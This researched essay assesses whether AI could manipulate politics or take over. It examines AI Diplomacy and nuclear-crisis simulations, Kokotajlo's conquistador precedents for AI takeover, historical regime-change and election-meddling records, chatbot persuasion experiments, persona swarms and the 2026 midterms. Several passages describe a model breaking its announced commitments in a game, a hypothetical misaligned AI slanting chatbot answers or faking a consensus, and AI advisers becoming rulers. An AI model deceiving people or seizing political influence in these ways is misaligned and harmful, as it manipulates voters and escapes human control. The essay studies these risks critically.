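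In 2022, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta presented Cicero, an AI that could play the full game of Diplomacy with people. It predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation, searched for a good move in response, and wrote messages that fitted its plan. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

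Cicero came close to what the strong version of the claim describes, on a very small scale. It forecast whether alliances would hold and used conversation to change the outcome. But it had learned from more than 40,000 recorded games with dialogue, and there is no comparable set of records for the collapse of a particular governing coalition.

Later language models need less of this special preparation. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets general models play the full game without any Diplomacy training. Larger models played best, and even fairly small ones played adequately. However, playing adequately against other models is much easier than beating experienced people.

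### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) looked more closely at how models reason about their opponents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, then chose a public statement and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

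| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

The models often judged each other accurately. Claude concluded that GPT-5.2 habitually bluffed, which was true in games without a deadline, and exploited this. Claude kept its word 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 noticed the mismatch but attributed it to poor self-control rather than deliberate deception.

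Payne measured the forecasts on a scale where 450 stands for using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out war. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

These forecasts failed badly when a deadline approached. In one game, GPT-5.2's threats had gone further than its actions for 18 turns. Gemini noted the pattern and forecast a conventional attack on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. One of the game's random accidents then escalated it to all-out war. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

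The deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation, and a dozen games per model is a small sample. The failure still matters to a planner, because she needs to know what a leader will do in a crisis, and most of what she can learn about that leader comes from ordinary times.

The models imitated human leaders poorly. Every model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, while no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing. A planner who had rehearsed the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis with these models would not have expected the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to end it by withdrawing his missiles, as he did. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human behaviour. He also cites a 2024 study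 by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive and couldn't represent meaningful differences between kinds of opponent.

### From the board to the cabinet room

Some of the skill in these games should carry over to real negotiations. A system that can keep track of six sets of promises and notice which ally has stopped replying would be useful to a negotiator. It might also suggest a hostile move that she had overlooked, which it could do without knowing how likely the move is.

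A simulation's probabilities are harder to trust, because the games used to test AI are simpler than real politics. A Diplomacy player can't postpone the turn, call an election or leak a rival's messages to a newspaper, and Payne's simulated leaders could choose from only 30 actions. No such list would have included Schabowski's mistake at the press conference, which opened the Berlin Wall. Diplomacy players also all want to control more of the map, whereas a minister who threatens to resign may want a policy, a better job or an excuse to leave. A losing player can start another game that evening, but someone who misjudges a coalition partner may wait years for a similar chance, by which time the partner will have changed too. Payne's models also had the advantage of forecasting other language models, which may resemble them more than a president does.

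### Has a simulated legislature predicted a real one?

Researchers can check simulations of politicians against real legislators, who vote often and whose votes are public. The results so far are preliminary.

*Simulating The U.S. Senate* (2024) simulated debates among members of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Experts rated the discussions as fairly believable, and some simulated senators moved towards bipartisan positions when the researchers introduced outside events. But a believable discussion can still end differently from the real one, and the project left replaying past sessions to future work.

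*Political Actor Agent* (2024) made the more useful comparison with legislators' actual votes. It built a profile of each legislator from 20 earlier votes and asked a language model whether that person would vote for, against or abstain. With GPT-4o-mini, this approach outperformed previous methods in every test. Because the votes had already happened, the model's training data may have included information about some of them.

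High accuracy on such votes can also mean little, because most legislators vote with their party most of the time. Suppose a government has 52 seats out of 100 and three of its members rebel against the budget. A simulation that always predicts loyalty will be right about 97 members but will wrongly predict that the budget passes. A planner would need a test in which researchers publish a forecast for every member before a close vote, then score only the forecasts for members who broke with their party.

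## How often have people succeeded in exploiting another society's divisions?

For centuries, conquerors and intelligence services have tried to exploit divisions in other societies without being able to rehearse in simulations. Their record gives a rough idea of what capable people with money and weapons can achieve, which is the baseline an AI would have to improve on.

### Three small armies

One precedent in the debate about AI comes from Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Kokotajlo was answering people who thought that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. He describes three commanders who had nothing like that:

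- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later the Aztec Empire, which had several million people, had fallen.
- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He kidnapped the emperor and gave orders through him.
- Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and by 1513 he had captured major ports around the Indian Ocean.

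All three found local allies. Kokotajlo thinks their weapons were better than their enemies', but not enough to explain the results. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. His "non-expert guess" is that the invaders were also more cunning in strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this kind of thing before. An AI might therefore need only a modest advantage. He imagines a war between two groups of people in which the group with AI advisers wins and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

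### What Tlaxcala wanted

The city-state of Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades when Cortés's men marched into its territory in September 1519. Its soldiers fought the Spaniards at first, but its leaders then offered them an alliance. *Native conquistadors* (2021), by the archaeologist David Carballo, credits the Tlaxcalans with supplying tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, shelter and knowledge of the country.

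Cortés then entered the island capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. In the spring of 1520 he left for the coast to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. While he was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Cortés returned and released Moctezuma's brother Cuitlahuac to calm the city. Cuitlahuac instead led the uprising and drove the Spaniards out, inflicting heavy losses.

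Kokotajlo writes that the conquistadors knew which outrages the locals would tolerate, but in Tenochtitlan they evidently didn't know. They survived because Tlaxcala took them in at a time when the Aztecs were urging every native kingdom to unite against the Spanish.

The allies besieged Tenochtitlan the following year, and it surrendered after 75 days, according to Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*. The historian Matthew Restall writes in Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers. Most of the others were former subjects of the Aztecs, and they watched to see who was winning. When the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in late June and executed them on top of the main temple, tens of thousands of allied soldiers went home. They returned in July, once the defenders had retreated into one district. The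 Ghanaian officers Singh describes chose sides during coups in much the same way.

The Tlaxcalans had their own plans for the Spaniards. On the way to Tenochtitlan, the army detoured to Cholula and massacred the city's lords. Cortés told his king that he had acted to prevent treachery. In Restall's account, which the historian Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra reviews in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2019), the massacre was the Tlaxcalans' idea. Cholula had recently left its alliance with them to join the Aztecs, and they used the Spaniards to punish it.

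Restall goes further and argues, more speculatively, that Moctezuma was never really a prisoner and kept the Spaniards near his zoo as additions to his collection. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), a Times Higher Education review of an earlier Restall book, complained that he sometimes attacks straw men. But the case that the local allies had their own aims doesn't depend on his claims about Moctezuma.

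The two sides also understood their alliance differently. Carballo explains that a victorious Mexican city normally collected tribute and left its subjects' politics and religion alone, whereas Spain was starting to rule its colonies directly. The Tlaxcalans therefore had reason to expect that they would end up stronger if they helped defeat the Aztecs. For a while they seemed to be right. Restall writes that in August 1521 Tlaxcala and another city, Tetzcoco, were poised to dominate the region, while the thousand or so Spaniards were far from controlling Mexico. The Spaniards' wars of conquest in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years.

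These accounts support Kokotajlo's main point, that a small group can help bring down a much larger power by joining its enemies. They give less support to his explanation, because finding the division took little cunning. The Tlaxcalans had been fighting the Aztecs for decades and knew far more about Aztec politics than Cortés did.

### A virus no one planned

Smallpox reached the Mexican mainland in April or May 1520, with the force that had come to arrest Cortés. Historians disagree about how many people it killed. Francis Brooks calls the epidemic mild, while others have put the deaths at up to half the population. Robert McCaa's *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1995) compares Spanish sources with those in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, and concludes that the death rate was several times higher than in European epidemics but below one-half.

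The political effects are clearer. Smallpox killed Cuitlahuac after only 80 days as ruler. New Aztec rulers usually established their authority by raiding subject towns, and his young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time to do this. Cortés won over the towns one by one, often through diplomacy. Rulers allied with the Spaniards also died, and Cortés claimed that people asked him to choose their replacements.

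The timing of Maxixcatzin's death also helped Cortés. McCaa notes that Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan leader, died of smallpox only after he had persuaded his people to stay loyal to the Spaniards. If he had died a few months earlier, the Tlaxcalans might have accepted the Aztecs' appeal and killed the Spaniards.

Kokotajlo has changed his mind twice about the role of disease. Critics persuaded him to add that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said the reading had not changed his overall opinion. His best evidence is Afonso, who needed neither a plague nor a civil war. But Afonso wanted to hold ports, not govern the empires behind them. He also failed to capture Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, so the Portuguese never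 fully closed the old trade route to Egypt.

For Mexico, the caveat seems right. Cortés used the disruption well, but he neither caused it on purpose nor foresaw it. An AI that planned to wait for similar luck might wait a long time. (Sable, in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, avoids the wait by creating its own epidemic.)

### The expeditions that failed

Suppose 30 captains each try to conquer a country by seizing hostages and looking for local allies, and three succeed. The method has a success rate of 10%, but someone who studies only the three successful captains may conclude that it works, because all three used it.

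Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that he picked convenient cases. He replies that three such conquerors from one small region in one period can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures. The first reply has some force because he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro when he began the essay, predicted a third case, and then found Afonso.

The second reply is wrong. Hernando de Soto had served under Pizarro in Peru and grown rich there. In 1539 he landed in Florida with more than 600 men, over three times as many as Pizarro had, and he regularly seized local chiefs. His expedition founded no colony. He died on the Mississippi three years after landing, and about half his men survived to reach Mexico. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. According to Cañizares-Esguerra,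 Restall finds that Cortés's own later expeditions to Honduras and California showed his incompetence.

De Soto's failure is especially hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's explanation, because De Soto had the experience that Kokotajlo thought made the difference. He found no large empire in Florida whose capital he could seize or whose subjects he could lead in revolt, so the condition of the target may have mattered more than the skill of the invader.

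None of this refutes the claim that such conquests are occasionally possible, since one success would prove it. To estimate how often attempts succeed, we need a list that includes the failures.

### Sixty-four attempts to replace a government

The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke compiled such a list for US operations in the Cold War. Her book *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts 64 covert and six overt attempts to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. She searched government archives for operations, and told the podcast *Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs* that she required at least three primary sources for each and had probably missed some. She counted an attempt as a success if it brought US-backed forces to power.

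The table combines her totals with figures from Rovner, Grauer and colleagues' *Roundtable 13-3* (2021), a set of reviews of the book. Ryan Grauer, a political scientist, took those figures from her data.

| Attempts | Number | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All covert | 64 | 25 (39%) |
| Covert, begun and finished 1947–1958 | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Covert, begun in the last decade of the Cold War | 16 | 6 (38%) |
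| All overt | 6 | 4 (67%) |

The 39% success rate at overthrowing governments partly reflects how the United States picked its targets. O'Rourke finds that it acted only when it could identify a plausible alternative government, which rules out many countries. Some of the 25 governments would have fallen even without American help. If a typical target had a 15% chance of losing power to the same opponents anyway, the operations raised that chance by 24 percentage points.

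The success rate also varied greatly with the target. The United States did best against weak states that were both democracies and U.S. allies. Its first 18 attempts against communist governments, where it had most to gain, all failed. It began 15 of them in 1949 and 1950, and 13 of those had failed by 1956. It tried three more between 1958 and 1961. All 18 relied on supporting dissident groups.

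Grauer finds it hard to see how a rational government could keep doing this. One possible answer comes from O'Rourke, who argues that keeping an operation covert moderately lowers its chance of success but greatly reduces what the government stands to lose, so officials concluded that they might as well try. This reasoning justifies repeated attempts only if each failure does the government little harm.

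These operations often had worse consequences than the planners expected. O'Rourke finds that most of them did not stay secret. Governments that survived an attempt were considerably more likely to get into a military dispute with the United States afterwards. Even when an operation succeeded, the new government was no less likely to have such a dispute over the next ten years than countries that the United States had left alone, and it did not vote with the United States more often at the United Nations.

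Targeted countries were also more likely to suffer a civil war or mass killing in later years, especially if the attempt had failed. The operations may not have caused all of this violence, because countries targeted for coups are often already unstable. Still, these results suggest that such operations are more likely to damage a society than to steer it as intended.

### The uprising that didn't come

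In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's south coast. The planners hoped the exiles could hold a beachhead while Fidel Castro's opponents rose up and his soldiers deserted. Castro's forces defeated the exiles within three days and captured more than 1,100 of them.

Something similar had worked in Guatemala in 1954. A small rebel force and a radio campaign had convinced army officers that President Jacobo Árbenz was finished, and the officers forced him to resign. Several planners of the Cuban operation had worked on the Guatemalan one. But Árbenz had depended on an army he didn't control, whereas Castro had replaced the old Cuban army with his own followers. Ernesto "Che" Guevara, one of Castro's closest allies, had been in Guatemala City when Árbenz fell and knew what to guard against. Once the attack began,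 Cuban police detained tens of thousands of suspected opponents, including many who might have led an uprising.

The planners could have known that a revolt was unlikely. In the spring of 1960, a survey of 1,000 Cubans in cities and towns, arranged by the American researcher Lloyd Free, found that 86% supported the government. The survey left out the countryside, some people may have been afraid to answer honestly, and opinion could have changed within a year. But the results did not suggest that Cubans were ready to rebel, and they seem to have had no influence on the decision.

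They also misjudged their own president. John F. Kennedy wanted to be able to deny American involvement, so he rejected a landing site near mountains where anti-Castro guerrillas were active. The planners chose the quieter Bay of Pigs, where swamps separated the exiles from anyone who might have joined them. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, later wrote in private notes that he had expected Kennedy to approve whatever was necessary once the invasion was in trouble, but Kennedy refused to send American troops.

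Some participants blamed the defeat on Kennedy's decision to cancel an air strike. More air support might have kept the exiles on the beach longer, but it wouldn't have made Cubans revolt. The CIA also plotted against Castro at least eight times, according to Yuhas (2025), in *Poison Cigars, Propaganda and Coups Litter C.I.A. History in Latin America*, but he stayed in power until he fell ill in 2006. If each plot had independently had a 39% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would have been 98%. But the plots weren't independent, because Castro remained well guarded and knew who his enemy was.

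### Three points of the vote

Interfering in an election is less ambitious than overthrowing a government, and it seems to work more reliably. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 elections between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried to help one side. That was about one in nine of the period's competitive national elections for executive office. His *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* (Oxford University Press) reports that the intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about 3 percentage points on average. In a two-candidate race, that turns a 48–52 defeat into a 51–49 victory.

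About two-thirds of the interventions were secret, but the open ones worked significantly better. Levin's main example is Yugoslavia in 2000, where the United States publicly promised to lift sanctions if President Slobodan Milošević lost. His opponent, Vojislav Koštunica, won with 51.7%. Levin estimates that without American help the two men would have finished close together in the first round, at roughly 43.4% and 46.5%, and neither would have won outright. He thinks Milošević could then probably have stolen the election without setting off the mass protests that forced him to resign.

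The promise worked because Yugoslavs knew who was making it and believed he could keep it. A hidden actor can't make such a promise, and only a government can lift its own sanctions, so a misaligned AI could use this tactic only by persuading a government to act for it.

*Meddling in the Ballot Box*, a summary of Levin's book from IERES, a research institute at George Washington University, also describes interventions as usually an "inside job" that happens only if an important domestic party or politician wants help. The 3-point average therefore comes mostly from elections in which the intervener had a willing partner. In a country's first competitive elections, interventions usually have no effect or harm the favoured side, perhaps because nobody yet knows how its voters behave. Levin used statistical controls, but great powers don't choose elections at random, so some of the difference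 may reflect which contests they chose.

### Russian posts on Twitter in 2016

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, made the best-known recent attempt to widen a society's divisions. Its employees posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 presidential election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the agency's posts could have reached 32 million American Twitter users in the eight months before the vote.

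Researchers surveyed 1,496 Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before that year's US presidential election. They also collected the posts that had appeared in these users' feeds, so they could check whether people who had received more Russian posts changed their views more than others did.

Most respondents received hardly any Russian posts. Just 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump. In the last month before the election, the average respondent received about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

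Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's opinions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. Their central estimate is that the posts reduced Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

That range rules out a large effect, but a gain at the top of it could have been decisive. Trump owed his victory to Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and won each of them by less than 0.8 points. Such a gain is unlikely, given who received the posts, but the survey alone can't exclude it. The estimates also depend heavily on a few people, since 1% of the sample is only about 15. And because people didn't receive the posts at random, other differences between those who received many and those who received few could have hidden an effect.

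The study covers one platform and leaves out images and videos. It also leaves out the other main part of Russia's effort, the theft and release of Democratic Party emails, which Levin thinks mattered more. Reason's *Meddling in the Ballot Box*, a review of his book, reports his estimate that without the media attention the leaks attracted, Hillary Clinton's lead in the national vote would have been 2 points larger, enough to win those three states. There is no way to test this estimate directly. But the two findings are compatible, because newspapers and television carried the stolen emails to voters, while the fake accounts had to compete with those outlets for attention.

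Eady and colleagues point out that such a campaign can also work through the reaction it provokes. Americans argued about Russian interference for years, which may have damaged their trust in elections more than the posts did.

### What better analysis could fix

The failures that look easiest to prevent are those where someone had the relevant facts and ignored them. A system that read everything available would have found the Cuban survey. A system that tracked the results of past operations would have detected by 1956 that supporting dissidents against communist governments didn't work. Without those operations, the United States' success rate would have been about one-half, according to the figures in Rovner and colleagues. Better targeting could have sent the Russian posts to undecided voters instead of strong Republicans.

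It is less certain that anyone would have acted on such advice. The CIA's planners wanted the Cuban operation to go ahead, and an AI adviser might have had as little influence on them as the survey did. An AI acting for itself wouldn't have to convince a superior, but it might be as reluctant as the planners were to abandon a favourite plan.

Other failures came from a lack of means. The United States knew in 1950 that Eastern Europe's secret police were effective, and a cleverer plan would still have needed agents whom the police couldn't catch. An army of 1,400 is also hard to hide, and the *New York Times* reported on the exiles' training camp in Guatemala three months before they landed in Cuba. An AI could plan without telling anyone, but any people it recruited could still talk.

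More intelligence can help an actor identify close elections without helping them shift more votes. An actor who forecasts well and can move the vote by 3 points will choose the contests where 3 points would change the result, but will have to leave the others alone. And no strategist in 1519 could have known that smallpox would kill the Aztec emperor soon after he defeated the Spaniards.

Allies are the hardest problem, because they have their own plans and can change them after the victory. Koštunica, whom the United States had helped to elect, opposed sending Milošević to the international war crimes tribunal in The Hague. Foresight may help in choosing allies, but controlling them takes lasting power. Spain gained that power over Mexico slowly, as ships brought more settlers and later epidemics killed much of the native population. Kokotajlo's AI advisers would also have to control their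 allies after their side had won. They could multiply much faster than Spanish settlers, but only if the people they had helped gave them the computers to run on.

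## How much political influence has AI achieved in practice?

A chatbot can talk to millions of people at once, and researchers have measured how much it changes their minds. That is only one kind of political influence. An actor can change one person's view, what a population believes, or what an institution does, and success at one doesn't ensure success at the others. For example, a million voters may turn against a budget without changing any votes in parliament, and a minister who changes her mind can block it before most voters have heard of it.

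The evidence about AI is good for individuals, patchy for populations and very thin for institutions. Most arguments about AI takeover depend on institutions.

### What a chatbot can do in ten minutes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so the difference between the groups' final ratings shows the effect of the conversation.

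Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Telling them to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Some methods that persuasion researchers favour, such as reframing an issue around the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only about 0.4 points, which is surprising given how much people worry about personally targeted propaganda.

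*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The studies disagree about whether conversation helps. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but in the British experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

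Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, doubling a 10-point effect would take about two million times as much computing power. Training mattered more, as two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. A small party could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help from a leading AI company. The small gains from size also give little support to the idea that a much larger model would be irresistible, although they don't rule out a new method of persuasion that none of these models used.

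### Facts, true and false

The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was, with each additional claim associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But the claims became less accurate as the models made more of them. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with about 78% under other instructions.

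David Rand, who worked on the study, said in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News) that a model required to supply many facts eventually runs out of good ones. Another result supports him. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Making false claims therefore helps an AI mainly when it has run out of true arguments.

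Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with the best combination of training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### Harder cases: candidates and elections

Changing Americans' minds about Donald Trump in 2024 was a harder test, because most had firm opinions about him, whereas people may hold their view of a planning law quite loosely. In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Trump or Kamala Harris.

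*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, reports that the effect was 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of support, and that about a third of it remained a month later. News accounts disagree about which candidate gained more. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters moved 1.51 points towards Trump, whereas Science News reports that the larger shift was towards Trump. Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the effect of the advertisements researchers had tested in the two previous presidential elections.

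People can move on this scale without changing their vote. If 0 means certain support for Trump and 100 means certain support for Harris, a Trump supporter who moves from 15 to 19 has become slightly less hostile to Harris but will still vote for Trump. According to Science News, the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote.

The effects were larger where opinions were less settled. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved supporters of the other side by about 10 points before their countries' 2025 elections. Chatbots also had double-digit effects in Massachusetts, on a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Here too, the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers prevented them from using facts. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

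### Champions at typing speed

These experiments compared AI with no persuasion or with a written message, but a campaign considering replacing its staff with AI needs to know whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

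| Persuader | Average effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They still lost by about 4 points. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points.

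The AI won largely because it wrote faster and gave more information, not because it understood people better. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the champion debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

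An AI can be the best persuader in these experiments without any special political foresight, such as knowing when a coalition will split or what its smallest party wants. The debaters also had a handicap that real advocates don't, because they couldn't use prepared text and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting.

People were poor at noticing falsehoods in these conversations. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

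Some of the effect extended to behaviour. In a separate experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children, so their choice had a real but very small financial cost. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years gave about 7 pence more.

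The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A campaign could work around this by holding its conversations in the week before the vote. A plan that takes years would require persuading the same people repeatedly, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

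### Who would agree to the conversation?

Participants in the comparison with experts earned about £12 an hour, and half of their conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. Few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much time for free. Because the researchers paid participants, their results show what happens when people listen, but not how many would listen without pay.

Suppose a campaign offers every voter a conversation with an AI and 2% accept. If each of them moves by 12.9 points, the average voter moves by about 0.26 points. Months later, when the effect has fallen to 1.9 points, the average shift is 0.04 points. A television advertisement that reaches 60% of voters and moves its viewers by half a point shifts the average voter by 0.3 points, slightly more than the initial effect of the conversations.

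The 2% may also be hard to influence, because people who choose to chat with a party's bot probably include many who already support the party, and conversations with supporters had little effect in the American experiment. Opponents can use chatbots too, and if both campaigns reach the same undecided voter, their efforts may largely cancel out.

Still, some political conversations with AI already happen outside experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert operations use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that runs such a chatbot, or a misaligned AI inside it, would already have an audience. It could choose which positions to argue for, or insert politics into unrelated answers. For example, Jacob Teeny, a psychologist quoted in Science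 News, imagines a chatbot answering a question about dinner by mentioning that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

The experiments tested open argument, so they don't measure how well an inconspicuous slant would work. An AI can't make 37 claims in one conversation and keep its slant inconspicuous. But the slant could reach far more people than any campaign's chatbot, and a small effect on an enormous audience may matter more than a large effect on volunteers.

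### Invented crowds

An AI might change what a population believes without persuading many people directly. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about networks of AI personas that pose as ordinary people. *Science* published their article, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, in 2026.

They define a swarm by five features. Its personas keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a common goal while varying the content and style of their posts, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision, and can work on several platforms. An ordinary network of fake accounts mostly repeats the same messages on a schedule, and platforms can detect it because so many accounts behave alike. In a swarm, one persona might complain about bus fares in Leeds and another might post about fishing, while both bring up the same political rumour.

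The main danger that Schroeder and colleagues describe is a false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, especially when those others appear to be independent. If 50 neighbours from different backgrounds all say the election commission is corrupt, that seems like much stronger evidence than one neighbour saying it 50 times. But a single operator could use a swarm to pose as all 50 neighbours.

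A false consensus could also set off a threshold cascade. In the version of Granovetter's crowd where the riot stalls at one person, one convincing fake participant would bring in everyone else. The swarm's operator would only have to change people's estimate of how many others are ready to act, not their opinion of the government. But that crowd was unusually fragile, and people in a square can see who is there, so an invented participant is more useful beforehand, when people at home are deciding whether to go.

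Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms rank posts and whether they check who is behind an account. Such swarms may not exist yet. UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy*, published by one co-author's university, calls full-scale swarms theoretical. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) still found no clear evidence in October that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, though it says the technology they need is becoming easier to get.

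The main question is whether a swarm of AI personas could win real followers. Schroeder and colleagues point out that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign depended on human staff, which limited how fast it could write and test messages. AI removes that limit. But the 2016 posts mostly reached a small number of people who already agreed with them, and writing faster for the same audience wouldn't have achieved much more. Personas that spend a year making friends in a fishing group, for example, might overcome this problem if the group's members accept people none of them has met.

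### The midterms of 2026

The American midterm elections in November tested the simpler uses of AI. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 of them, mostly from Republican sponsors. Two Democrats won after being targeted by these advertisements. One advertisement showed James Talarico, a candidate for the Senate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon, and another showed Abdul El-Sayed, in Michigan, laughing at cards celebrating the attacks of 11 September 2001.

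The spending and the victories don't show how well the advertisements worked. Most of the $187 million paid for showing them, and the sponsors might have spent much of that on ordinary attack advertisements if AI hadn't existed. Talarico and El-Sayed might also have won by more if the advertisements hadn't run. According to CNA, researchers and strategists found many of the scenes too absurd to believe, and the New York Times suggested that voters may have seen the advertisements as manipulative.

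Fake accounts were common but attracted few readers. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, describes a study by Cyabra, a social media monitoring company. Cyabra examined about 274,000 posts by 168,000 accounts that discussed six races between 31 August and 19 October. It classified about 19,300 of the accounts as fake or coordinated, and linked roughly one post in nine to them. These accounts wrote a quarter of the replies to the candidates' posts in the race for governor of Georgia.

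Yet real users accounted for 99.8% of the views on X. If fake accounts wrote one post in nine there, as they did across the four platforms Cyabra studied, an average real post drew about 60 times as many views as a fake one. Cyabra sells fake-account detection, so it has no obvious reason to understate the importance of fake accounts. It found no evidence that the networks changed any votes, and it doesn't know who ran them. People operated some of the accounts themselves, so these figures don't measure only what AI achieved.

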